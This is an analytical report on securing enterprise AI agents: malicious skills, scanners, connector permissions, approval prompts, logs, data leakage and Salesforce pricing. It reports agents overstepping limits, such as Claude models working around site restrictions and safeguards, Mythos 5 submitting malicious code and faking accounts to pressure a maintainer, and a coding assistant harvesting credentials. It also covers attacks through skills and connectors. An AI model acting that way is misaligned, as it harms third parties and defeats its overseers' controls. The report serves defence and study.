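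Scanning a whole marketplace is difficult because so few skills are malicious. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Among the 98,380 skills, it would catch about 141 of the 157 malicious ones and raise about 1,960 false alarms, or 14 for every malicious skill caught. A marketplace with paid reviewers could check all the flagged skills. A company that scans the 20 skills it installs would usually get at most one false alarm.

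### Why a skill is harder to vet than a software package

A reviewer of ordinary software can read the code, and a program can list the files and network addresses that the code uses. But the effect of a skill's instructions depends on the model, the user's request and whatever else is in the context window, so a reviewer would have to imagine every request that might trigger them.

A skill's scripts cause a different problem, because the model sees only their output. In a demonstration that Li and colleagues describe, the model read the instructions for a skill advertised as an image converter but never saw its code. The skill returned normal results to the agent while installing ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment.

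A skill's text and scripts can be dangerous in combination, so reviewing them separately can miss the danger. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a test built from real public skills, finds that risk often arises this way. Obviously malicious skills were mostly a single SKILL.md file, while skills whose danger depended on context were more likely to include code and other files.

Harmful and useful skills do many of the same things. The renewal skill reads contracts and transcripts and then writes messages to people outside the company, and a skill built to steal contracts would do the same. To tell them apart, a scanner needs information about what each skill is for, and the only statement of a skill's purpose is the description its author wrote.

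Approval is also too broad and lasts too long. Li and colleagues point out that one approval typically covers everything the agent can do in every later session, even after the author changes the skill. The optional list of allowed tools doesn't solve this, because Claude Code uses it but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it.

OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, an earlier way to extend a model, were much safer by design than skills. Each plugin ran on its developer's server, could perform only the operations it had declared, and was reviewed before publication. But plugins required programming to write and couldn't describe a procedure with many steps. Few developers adopted them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Skills succeeded partly because they don't have those restrictions.

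### Skills that are safe alone and harmful together

Reviewing skills one at a time can miss risks that arise when an agent uses several in the same job. Xie and colleagues treat the risk of a sequence of skills as a product:

risk = (chance that the agent follows the sequence) × (chance that the sequence then causes harm)

If an agent chains two skills in 40% of jobs and the chain does damage half the time, the risk is 20%, even if neither skill ever does damage alone. Their test, SCR-Bench, runs skills in a simulated environment and counts an attack only if something in that environment changes. It covers three ways in which skills can combine badly:

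- **One skill finds a target and another acts on it.** The combinations caused harm in 33.6% of trials, and the same skills alone in almost none.
- **One skill vouches for a later action.** After a skill for security checks gave its approval, agents went on to make a harmful installation in more than 96.5% of trials with four of the five models.
- **One skill's advice passes for permission.** Agents approved 27.0% of risky requests when they had such advice, compared with 15.7% without it.

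In the sales manager's job, a note from one skill that a discount "appears documented" might persuade the agent that somebody had approved it.

The researchers built scenarios that contained a harmful combination, so these rates don't show how often one exists in a real library. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) reports a scan of pairs of skills in one public registry, in which reviewers, with help from language models, judged a sample of the flags. They found that 18.2% were real risks and the rest were false alarms. That implies about 14,000 real risks in the registry, all of which would be missed by scanning each skill separately. A company with 20 skills has just 190 pairs and could review every flag by hand.

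In the same study, the team kept a harmful request fixed and changed only the installed skills. Agents complied most often with no skills installed, which complicates the idea that extra skills make a model misbehave. Skills determined what the agent could reach, and whether the agent used that access depended on the model.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents on harmful requests with and without a useful, harmless skill. Of 151 runs that were safe without the skill, 50 became unsafe with it, although in 24 of those the agent didn't finish the harmful task. Some of the change may be chance, since agents vary from run to run. The count also leaves out any runs that were unsafe without the skill and became safe with it. Whether skills weaken a model's judgment may depend on the skills and the requests.

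### Signatures and review

A digital signature proves that a skill comes from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed its files since it was signed. Signatures would have made ClawHavoc's lookalike names less convincing. Badhe and Tiwari note that a signature doesn't show whether a skill's description is honest, because a deceptive author can sign a deceptive skill.

Companies could also tie approval to an exact copy of the skill, so that any change required a new approval. This would stop a trusted skill from turning malicious in an update, but staff would have to approve every correction too, and might stop reading the changes.

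Neither measure covers material outside the skill's folder. In June 2026 researchers at the vendor Air Security got a skill through a community repository's review, advertised it on Instagram and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The skill's files were harmless, but it relied on an outside page that the researchers controlled and later changed. Every scanner they tried therefore found nothing, and a check on the files would have passed before and after the change. The simplest protection is to copy outside material into the skill and fix the version of every package it uses.

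### Scanners

Rule-based scanners, such as those from Cisco and Nvidia, check a skill's files for known warning signs. They are fast and can show what triggered a flag, but they can't judge whether a suspicious step is necessary for the skill's purpose. Newer scanners use a language model to judge this.

SkillLite, from Ou and colleagues, detects malicious skills using a model small enough for a company to run on its own machines, so the company doesn't have to send private skills elsewhere. Ordinary software collects the suspicious steps in a skill, and the model compares them with what the skill is supposed to do. SkillLite's F1 scores were 0.905 and 0.966 on two benchmarks but 0.807 on confirmed malicious skills from real marketplaces. F1 combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

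If the scanner wrongly flagged as many skills as it missed, a score of 0.807 would mean that it missed about one malicious skill in five and that about one in five of its flags was wrong. In a real marketplace, where malicious skills are much rarer than in a test, a much larger share of its flags would be wrong. At 19.4 seconds per skill, scanning the 98,380 skills from the earlier study would take one machine about three weeks.

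### Permission lists for each skill

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the permission system of Android phones. Each skill comes with a list of what it may do, and software outside the model checks every action against the list, then allows the action, refuses it or asks the user. A small separate agent first works out what access a command or script needs.

The sales manager's renewal skill could have permission to search tickets, read accounts and transcripts, and write drafts. If someone altered the skill, SkillGuard would block it from uploading the transcripts but would allow it to put a false promise in a draft, because it has permission to write drafts.

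That limit may partly explain why about one attack in five still worked against SkillGuard in tests with three coding agents. SkillGuard cut the success rate of attacks blended into a skill's normal instructions from 35.3% to 20.7%, and of more obvious attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%. Pan and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous permissions need narrower limits, such as a list of approved addresses instead of general network access.

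The agents used 24.7% more tokens on average. They completed as many ordinary tasks as before in two of the three products and slightly fewer in the third. Most skill authors don't write permission lists, so a company that wanted this protection would have to write them for every skill it installed.

### Filters on what the agent reads

Filters probably make attacks that arrive in content less likely to succeed. Anthropic's browser agent uses one filter to check what Claude reads for signs of injection and another to review risky actions before they happen. With Opus 5, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without these filters and in none of 129 scenarios with them. The test is too small to show that the filters stop every attack, because zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

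Filters helped the earlier Opus 4.6 much less. In the screen-operating test, they reduced the attackers' success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. These rates don't measure how often a filter blocks harmless pages and actions by mistake, which can be a serious problem, as Zapier found with a different safety filter in Claude Fable 5.1.

Content filters also do little against malicious skills. Li and colleagues explain that training a model to rank trusted instructions above untrusted data doesn't help either, because an agent already treats an installed skill as trusted.

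## Whether permissions, approvals and logs keep agents within their task

An agent can also exceed its task without being attacked. The sales manager's agent might correct an outdated contact in the customer database, or close a ticket on the assumption that the renewal email settled the matter. The services would accept both changes if the manager's account allowed them. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) repeats press reports that an agent in Australia, asked to get a user a place in an early gym class, got into the gym's system and removed someone else's booking to make room.

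### Whose rights the agent uses

A service decides what to allow based on the identity attached to a request, and an agent often uses its user's identity. On Salesforce's MCP servers, for example, every tool call runs with the rights of the person who logged in, according to the company's *Security Best Practices*.

An agent can also have its own identity, which suits one that works overnight for a whole department. GitHub recommends a similar arrangement, called a workload identity, for MCP servers. The cloud platform verifies the program's identity, so nobody has to store a password for it. A company can give such an identity fewer rights than any employee has, and can disable it without cutting off anyone's access.

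| Identity on the request | What limits the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | The user's own rights | Logs may not separate the agent's actions from the person's |
| The agent's own | The rights the company gave the agent | People may get at data through the agent that they couldn't open themselves |
| Both, in one token | The rights that the user and the agent share | Every service has to support it |

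SAP recommends the combined token, but many services don't yet offer it.

A token works for only one server, called its audience, whichever identity it carries. If an attacker took over the help desk's server and collected the tokens sent there, the customer database would still reject them. This protection depends on the database's server checking each token's audience, signature and expiry date on every request.

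With company-managed login, the company's identity system controls who gets which connector. Anthropic lets an administrator tie a connector to existing staff groups in systems such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra. Someone who moves from sales to finance can then lose the sales connectors without disconnecting each one. But companies usually set up these groups to control what people may open, and access that suits careful salespeople may be too broad for agents.

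### A connector for company cards

Pliant, a provider of business payment cards, launched a connector in December 2026 that lets Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and other agents work with a company's card spending. For example, a finance manager could ask Claude to file last month's Slack charges under software. The Paypers describes the connector's permissions in some detail.

1. An administrator has already switched the connector on. For now this covers the whole company, because Pliant can't yet enable it for selected members.
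2. The manager connects with a personal Pliant account. The connector has no permissions of its own.
3. Claude searches the transactions. Pliant checks the request against the manager's role and returns what that role may see.
4. Claude asks the manager to approve the change.
5. Pliant checks the role again, files the charges and records the call.

Pliant runs every check except the approval in step 4, which the agent's software handles. Pliant's *Example Use Cases* explains that most AI tools ask before making a change by default, and users can change which tools need approval. If the manager has switched the prompts off, step 5 goes ahead in the same way, because Pliant still receives a valid request from an authorized person.

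Some limits don't depend on the prompt. The connector never sends money or returns a full card number, and Pliant's *Access & Permissions* sets a tighter rate limit for changes than for reading. It also rules out replacing cards, which The Paypers lists among the connector's abilities. Administrators can test whether the connector replaces cards.

The ban on sending money doesn't cover card limits, which the connector can adjust. If an agent mistakenly raises a limit from $1,000 to $10,000, whoever holds the card can spend ten times as much.

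Role checks can also lead an agent to give wrong answers. A team manager sees only that team's spending, so a search for missing receipts may return nothing even though other teams have dozens. Pliant warns that an empty result may mean the user can't access the data. An agent that overlooks the warning would report that the company has no missing receipts.

### Access wider than the task

To file the Slack charges, the agent only needs to search transactions and set a category. If a finance manager with a senior role gave it access, it could also block types of merchant, change card limits and deactivate colleagues' accounts.

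This happens because scopes and roles describe kinds of action, but a task involves particular records at a particular time. The sales manager's agent needs 25 customer records on a Monday morning. If the company has 2,000 customers, a permission to "read accounts" covers all of them, 80 times as many as the agent needs, every day of the week. Writing a separate scope for each task would often take longer than the task itself.

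Time limits remove some of an agent's unneeded access. Ping Identity sells a gateway that gives agents access for a fixed period, applies rules to individual tools and can send an agent's request for access through the same approval steps as a person's. The sales manager's agent could have an hour's access to the few tools it uses. During that hour it could still read all 2,000 accounts unless the database also limited which records it could read.

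### Lending rights to the wrong person

The problem gets worse when a server has more rights than the person using it. Suppose the sales manager's company builds its own MCP server for the customer database and gives it a single login that can read every account. A contractor who may see only northern customers asks an agent for all contracts above $100,000. The server confirms that the contractor's token is genuine, then queries the database with its own login. Because that login can read every account, the database returns every large contract in the country.

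Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide authority uses that authority for someone who lacks it. The contractor may intend no harm and may not notice that some of the customers are outside the north.

GitHub's remedy is for the server to take the user's identity from the validated token, look up what that user may do, and restrict every database query and cache lookup accordingly. Cache lookups are easy to forget, but if the sales manager asked for the same list a minute earlier, a server that didn't restrict them could give the contractor the stored answer without querying the database.

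A shared agent can also be a confused deputy. If the sales department's agent has its own login to all four services, anyone who can message it can ask for anything it can read. Running each request with the asker's rights prevents this, but it lets the agent do everything the asker can do. A token that identifies both the agent and the asker is better where services accept it.

### Connectors that change after approval

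An administrator approves a connector as it is on the day of approval, and it can change afterwards. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors that were already live in the two products. Of these, 931 (37%) changed in some way.

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
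| Connectors that began giving the model general instructions | 283 |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for changing data | 21 |

PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, and many of the changes in its headline figure are probably harmless, such as a clearer tool description. The most worrying change, gaining write access, affected only 21 connectors, or 0.8% of the total. Even so, if a company used 20 connectors and each had that chance of gaining write access, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one did so within the six weeks.

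Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32 and from one scope to 34. Dropbox's went from 8 tools to 24, and ChatGPT flags four of its tools as able to delete or overwrite data, up from none. Slack, Dropbox and the spending platform Brex seem to account for about two thirds of all the new scopes, so a company could learn a good deal by watching a few large vendors.

New scopes are usually easier to notice than new tools, because a service normally has to ask the user to agree again before it issues a broader token. A new tool that works within the old scope doesn't need new consent. For example, a company may accept a broad scope in May, when the connector can only search, and find in June that a new tool lets the agent delete files with the same token.

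ChatGPT has added a newer route, a field that lets a connector put general instructions directly into the model's context window. Aleph, for instance, uses its connector to instruct agents to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. Aleph probably wants the feedback to improve its product, but an agent's report could include the customer data it was working on.

Administrators can limit connectors in all the main AI applications, though PromptArmor finds that some offer finer control than others. Claude has settings for individual tools. A list of approved tools would stop this kind of drift only if the application blocked each new tool until someone reviewed it.

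### Working around a restriction

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company described most of the behaviour as persistence. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a model that couldn't finish its task as given would work around the obstacle instead of stopping.

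One model ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used that flaw to complete the calculation. Mythos 5 twice reached public data that normally costs money, using access tokens that the sites send to visitors' browsers. The tokens were genuine, so checking them alone could not have shown that the owner wanted payment. Several models also got around a limit that Anthropic had placed on their web tools as a safeguard.

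Other cases came from gaps in the instructions. Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of a form, but the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. While producing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

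Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes Anthropic as finding that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". The White House responded by requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did not say how many runs went as intended, so we can't tell from these cases how often such incidents happen.

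In July, the UK's AI Security Institute saw more serious behaviour when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed and harmed nobody. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organizations.

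The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people despite* reports that the institute then replayed the situation after editing the model's summary of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. When researchers separately asked the model whether attacking would be harmful, it often said yes and then attacked anyway.

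Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, against 0% to 13% for three other models. All the replays started from one point in the transcript, so the 83% does not measure how often the model attacks strangers in general. An agent that writes renewal emails is also in a very different position from one told to break into a network. Adding a fact to the context window did not restrain the model. This finding seems the most likely to apply elsewhere, and it strengthens the case for hard limits outside the context window.

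The security vendor NordLayer described two much more ordinary workplace cases. In TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a settings file for one access token, but the file also contained production passwords and the login for a personnel system. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. Later, when it worked in a copy of the project without the file, it collected every credential stored in the computer's environment variables, which are settings that any program on the computer can usually read.

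NordLayer's expert, Vakaris Noreika, blames agents' failure to know a company's rules or remember them between sessions. That explanation fits the later search for credentials, but in the first ten sessions the assistant was following a written instruction. The company had stored several secrets, although the task needed only one. For similar reasons, GitHub advises against keeping secrets in environment variables and recommends a vault that issues each program only the secrets it needs.

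In the other case, a company had set up its connector so that an assistant could not read certain pages in Confluence, an internal documentation product. An employee asked whether a separate API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The restriction applied to the connector, but the employee's own account could still open the pages another way.

### How much a person's approval is worth

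An approval prompt would not have helped in the Confluence case, because the employee wanted the result. Prompts let users refuse actions they dislike, but they do little to stop actions that the user wants and the company forbids.

Approval prompts also work only if people read them, and there is little direct evidence on how often people approve an agent's actions without checking. Approval rates alone would not settle this, because a 95% rate could mean that the agent is right 95% of the time or that users aren't checking. A better test would mix a few deliberately wrong requests in with the real ones and measure how often users refuse them. A company could run this test on its own staff with harmless examples.

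A reviewer's attention would probably fail when an agent makes many changes. If the finance manager's agent refiles 300 charges and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes six mistakes. Reading each change for ten seconds would take 50 minutes, probably longer than doing some of the filing by hand. If the manager reads one in ten and approves the rest, the chance of missing all six mistakes is about 53% (0.9⁶). A single prompt for the whole batch would be even quicker, and easier to approve without opening it.

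Approval suits the sales manager's request better. The request makes 26 calls, but asking about the 14 that only read would mostly get the manager used to clicking "allow". Asking about the six emails makes more sense because they are few, hard to take back, and easy to judge from the text on the screen. Pliant similarly advises companies to keep human approval for moving money.

A vendor could also ask for approval of its riskiest actions itself. Some MCP hosts let a server send the user to a web page in the middle of a call, so Pliant could ask members to confirm a higher card limit on its own site. Members would see this request even if they had switched off prompts in Claude. An agent operating the user's browser might still click the button, which is a reason to also ask for a code from the user's phone.

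### Checking when agents share the work

Companies sometimes split a job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that such teams often did less checking than one agent working alone.

In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27:

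(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents had to choose between the two goals. One version of the experiment used a single agent, and the other used a manager agent that divided the work among eight coding agents, all running the same model. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program detected.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team scored about 59 percentage points below the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On another task, involving a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or from how the team did on a different task.

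Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely than a single agent to run the complete program on real data, so they found fewer of the missed patients. When they did find a problem, they were more likely to leave it alone because it lay outside their part. After adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage over the team fell from 24 points to 4. For the recommender, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

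Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were given safety instructions. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The most dependable fix was to have the manager write a safety document for everyone and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, this scored about 32 points higher than the ordinary team.

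All the models were Claude models, and some of the researchers work at Anthropic. The tasks also forced a choice between safety and money, which writing a renewal email rarely does. But the same mechanism could affect the sales manager's job. If one agent searched tickets, another matched companies and a third wrote emails, each could do its part correctly while nobody checked that all six large accounts had a draft.

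This remedy conflicts with least privilege, the principle of giving each program only the access it needs. The safety lead could change any file in the project, whereas least privilege would confine each agent to its own part. For the sales job, a reasonable compromise might be a checking agent that can read everything the others produce and can stop the emails, but can't edit or send them. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, and the lead may have helped partly because it could fix things directly.

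### What logs can establish

When something goes wrong, investigators can start with the services' own records. Salesforce's logs show the operations an agent performed for each user, the data it touched, the time, and which calls came through the company's MCP servers. Because agents and people share the same user names, an investigator couldn't tell whether the sales manager or the agent changed a contact without that last detail.

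A job is harder to follow when it passes through several services. GitHub recommends a correlation ID, a unique label included in every log entry for the same request. Workato's *MCP Control Plane* describes how the company's integration software uses the user's identity to link a tool call at the gateway to the changes it caused in the systems behind it. The user's identity alone may not show which agent made a change if the same person has two running at once. A correlation ID can't trace a request past the first service that doesn't record it, and such a gap is likely when a different vendor runs each service.

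Separate services, like a vendor's gateway, log an agent's actions but not the model's decisions behind them. If the agent writes to the wrong Harlow, the services record an ordinary lookup and draft, and only the host's transcript of the job includes the model's decision to match the two names. A company that wants to explain its agent's mistakes has to keep those transcripts, which contain the same customer data as the services and need the same protection.

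Developers can also use stored transcripts to look for problems they did not check for at the time. After Anthropic learned of four incidents in which Claude had reached the real internet during hacking exercises, it searched its stored transcripts for others. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence about internet access, but such a search cannot find kinds of problems it was not designed to detect.

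Logging an action doesn't mean that anyone reads the log. Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called that delay unacceptable. An automatic alert for every form an agent submits would have revealed the tip sooner, but at a company whose agents submit forms all day, staff would soon ignore the alerts.

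### Where the data goes after the check

Permission checks apply when an agent asks a service for data. The service's answer then goes to the company that runs the model, and sometimes further. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors in Claude's directory and found that 189 appeared to pass requests to a second AI service. The sales manager may have approved a connector to the transcript vendor without realizing that the vendor sends the transcripts to another company's model.

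From July to November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos tested whether prompts leak by sending AI providers nearly two million of them containing fake passwords, keys and web addresses. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use these fakes, so each use meant that someone had seen a prompt. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data leaked from at least three providers. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred keys for Amazon's cloud, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests.

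Dragos also tested marketplaces that pass each request to one of many model hosts, and found that several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging, without a break-in. Some US providers sent prompts on to Chinese AI organizations, and one planted link turned up in a company's internal chat in China. Settings meant to prevent data retention did not always work. HD Moore, who led the research, says that a privacy setting binds only the first service that receives a request.

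These results don't give a leak rate for any particular provider, and a couple of hundred stolen keys is a tiny share of two million prompts. Moore recommends going directly to a leading provider, choosing a marketplace carefully or running the model oneself, so the risk evidently depends on the route to the model. But a customer can't see most of that route, and scopes and roles in the help desk or the database don't affect it.

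Credentials are the easiest thing to protect. A vault keeps them out of the model's context window, and a filter can remove anything in a prompt that looks like a key. Neither method works for the rest of the sales manager's data. A filter can't recognize Harlow's contract value as a secret, and the agent needs that value in its context to tell whether Harlow is a large account.

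## Whether outside agents are displacing built-in AI features

Companies are connecting outside agents to their software despite these risks, but they may still be keeping the assistants built into it. Displacement could mean that people use the built-in assistants less, that vendors earn less from them, or that vendors turn them into services that outside agents call. The failure of an assistant that hardly anybody ever used doesn't count as displacement.

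Salesforce is a good test case because it sells built-in agents, allows outside ones, and publishes some figures on both. Its main built-in products are Agentforce, a platform of ready-made and custom agents, and Slackbot, Slack's assistant.

### Use of both kinds is growing

Salesforce (2026) reports that weekly calls to its MCP servers grew more than sixfold from the previous quarter in the quarter to 31 October 2026. Slackbot's monthly users rose 75% from the previous quarter to more than 2 million. Salesforce also counted 7.2 billion "agentic work units", roughly the tasks that AI agents complete on its platform. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) gives a recalibrated figure of 4 billion for the quarter before. Part of this 80% rise may come from counting more products, because the new total includes work by Fin and Qualified, which Salesforce acquired.

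None of these figures shows a built-in assistant losing use, but growth rates alone can't rule it out. Salesforce hasn't published the number of MCP calls. Suppose that last quarter people sent Slackbot 10,000 requests and outside agents sent Salesforce 200. If Slackbot's requests grew by 75% and the outside agents' requests grew sixfold, this quarter's totals would be 17,500 and 1,200, and the outside agents' share would have risen from 2% to 6%. If the outside agents had started at 5,000 requests, the same growth would have taken them to 30,000 and their share from 33% to 63%, even though Slackbot was still growing quickly.

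The sixfold growth probably started from a low base. The Headless 360 MCP server, which opens the platform to any agent, entered public beta in July 2026, according to a Salesforce post carried by Targeted News Service. The previous quarter ended that month, so the growth is partly measured against a server that was a few weeks old. Companies were also trying it before they knew what it would cost. As of 24 September, Redress Compliance, which advises Salesforce's customers on their contracts, had still found no standalone price (*Salesforce Headless 360 pricing in 2026*, 2026).

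A call is also a much smaller unit than a user or a question. If the sales manager's customer database ran on Salesforce, an agent that looked up the 25 companies one at a time would make 25 calls, while a person might send Slackbot one message.

Both kinds of use can grow at once because much of the work is new. If the manager never had time to compare tickets with renewal promises, asking Claude to do it takes no work away from Slackbot. Many built-in agents also do jobs that an employee's assistant can't take over, such as answering customer chats. Salesforce says the support agent at Engine, one of its customers, resolves half of all customer chats without a person. Built-in products that staff use, such as Slackbot, are the most exposed to competition.

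Some jobs may count as use of both outside agents and built-in AI features. Redress Compliance (2026) describes Headless 360 as exposing Agentforce along with everything else, so an outside agent could call one of Salesforce's own agents.

Bundling also helps Slackbot's user numbers. In September Salesforce put Slackbot and another assistant, Agentforce Coworker, into all three tiers of its new editions. Some of the new users may have tried Slackbot because it was already there. That is an advantage for the vendor, but it doesn't show that those users preferred Slackbot to Claude.

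### Why revenue is a poor test so far

Salesforce's revenue for the quarter was $11.6 billion, 13% more than a year earlier. That includes $470 million from Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce bought. *Salesforce Aktienanalyse* (2026), a German analysis of the company's shares, puts growth without Informatica at just under 9%:

(11.63 − 0.47) / 10.26 = 1.088

A year earlier the company was growing at 8% to 9%, so its AI products have neither sunk the business nor transformed it.

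Losing Agentforce business to outside agents would hardly change Salesforce's total revenue. Faisal gives conflicting dates for Agentforce's revenue milestones, but the dates imply revenue of between $1 billion and $1.5 billion a year by the summer. Salesforce expects about $46.3 billion in total this financial year, so Agentforce makes up roughly 2% to 3%. If outside agents took half of Agentforce's business, Salesforce's revenue would fall by 1% to 2%.

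Agentforce's own revenue would be a better test, but Salesforce left the figure out of its December results after publishing it for four quarters, according to The Business Times' *Salesforce gives outlook that misses estimates, fuelling malaise* (2026). A quarter earlier, it had said it would report the figure only at milestones. A company might do this because the number is disappointing, or because bundling makes it hard to say how much of an edition's price pays for its AI. Faisal points out that the figure was still rising when Salesforce stopped publishing it.

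Two other figures look stronger. MarketBeat's machine-written summary of Salesforce's call with investors reports that bookings for AI products rose 180% in a year, and that customers used nearly 150% more Flex Credits, the units in which they pay for some AI services, than in the previous quarter. But some of that growth may bring in little extra revenue. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* describes a Salesforce contract that gives unlimited use of Agentforce and some other products for a fixed fee over two or three years, so a customer can double its use without paying more. Miguel Milano, then the chief revenue officer, said the company was willing to lose money on some AI deals.

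Upgrades are just as hard to interpret. In the December call Milano cited a survey of Salesforce's sales staff, in which employee productivity and access to Agentforce came up in nearly 80% of upgrades to premium editions. That figure calls for caution because it relies on sellers' accounts of why customers bought, and because the premium editions have also been the way to get Claude. In August Salesforce announced Claudeforce, a plugin that brings its software into Claude. *Why Salesforce's Licensing Problem May Damage Claudeforce's Adoption Numbers* (Semjonova, 2026) quotes chief executive Marc Benioff as telling investors that anyone who wanted it would have to move to a premium edition. Some upgrades that look like demand for the built-in agents may therefore be demand for an outside one.

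Investors don't seem to know either. The shares gained about 23% within days of the August results, according to 董's Chinese article *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”*, which is based on The Information's coverage. After the December results they lost about 9% in a few hours, although the sales forecast missed analysts' average estimate by less than 1%.

### What Salesforce charges outside agents

On 2 December, Salesforce set prices for outside agents that depend on whom the agent works for. According to MarketBeat, Patrick Stokes, who runs applications and marketing at Salesforce, explained that eligible editions include some capacity for personal agents, which act for one user, and that customers who need more can upgrade to the top edition, Max. Customers pay in Flex Credits for agents that work across an organization. LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) describes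 the same division, with the credits applying when the more autonomous agents use Salesforce's MCP server.

According to Constellation Research's *Salesforce revamps Agentforce pricing with Flex Credits* (2025), Salesforce introduced the credits in May 2025 at $500 per 100,000, and each action by an Agentforce agent used 20 credits, or $0.10. Suppose a call by an outside agent costs the same and the sales manager's company keeps records of its 2,000 customers in Salesforce.

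| Job | Calls to Salesforce | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's own agent looks up 25 companies every Monday | 1 a week | None, if the edition is eligible |
| A shared agent does this for 20 managers | 20 a week | $104 |
| The same, looking up one company per call | 500 a week | $2,600 |
| A shared agent checks every customer overnight, 25 per call | 80 a night | $2,920 |
| The same, one customer per call | 2,000 a night | $73,000 |

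The charge hardly matters for the Monday job, but for the overnight agent it is either $2,920 or $73,000, depending on how one tool is designed. The vendor designs the tools on its own server, and under this kind of pricing it earns more from tools that return one record at a time, though having to serve the extra calls gives it a reason not to design them that way. A customer comparing vendors should therefore ask both what a call costs and how many records it can return.

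Core, the cheapest of the new editions, includes 500,000 credits, worth $2,500 at the 2025 price. If outside agents can use them, the credits would cover 25,000 calls, or only 12 nights of the overnight agent checking customers one by one.

Personal agents can also become expensive if managers outgrow their allowance and upgrade from Core, at $195 per user per month, to Max, at $550. Upgrading all 20 managers would cost the company 20 × $355 × 12 = $85,200 more per year. At $0.10 per call, the same money would buy about 170 calls per manager every working day. Few managers' agents would need that many, so the upgrade makes sense mainly for a company that wants what else Max includes, such as its 2.75 million credits.

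Which editions qualify for free capacity also matters because few customers have bought the higher ones. Premium editions made up about 6% of licences for Salesforce's sales and service products in October. If only those qualified, most sales managers would get no free capacity for a personal agent. Including Core would extend the allowance to many more people as customers moved to the new editions.

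Pricing that depends on whom an agent works for gives companies a reason to run a shared agent under one employee's login. This would save credits, but the companies would lose the narrower permissions and clearer logs that come with giving the agent its own identity.

Customers also pay for the outside agent itself. In April Anthropic began to charge large companies $20 per user per month plus the cost of the computing they use, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Switches to Usage-Based Billing for Enterprise Customers*. They had been paying up to $200 per user for a plan with a set amount of discounted use. A company whose agents work in Salesforce can now get usage bills from both the model's developer and the software vendor.

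### How other vendors charge

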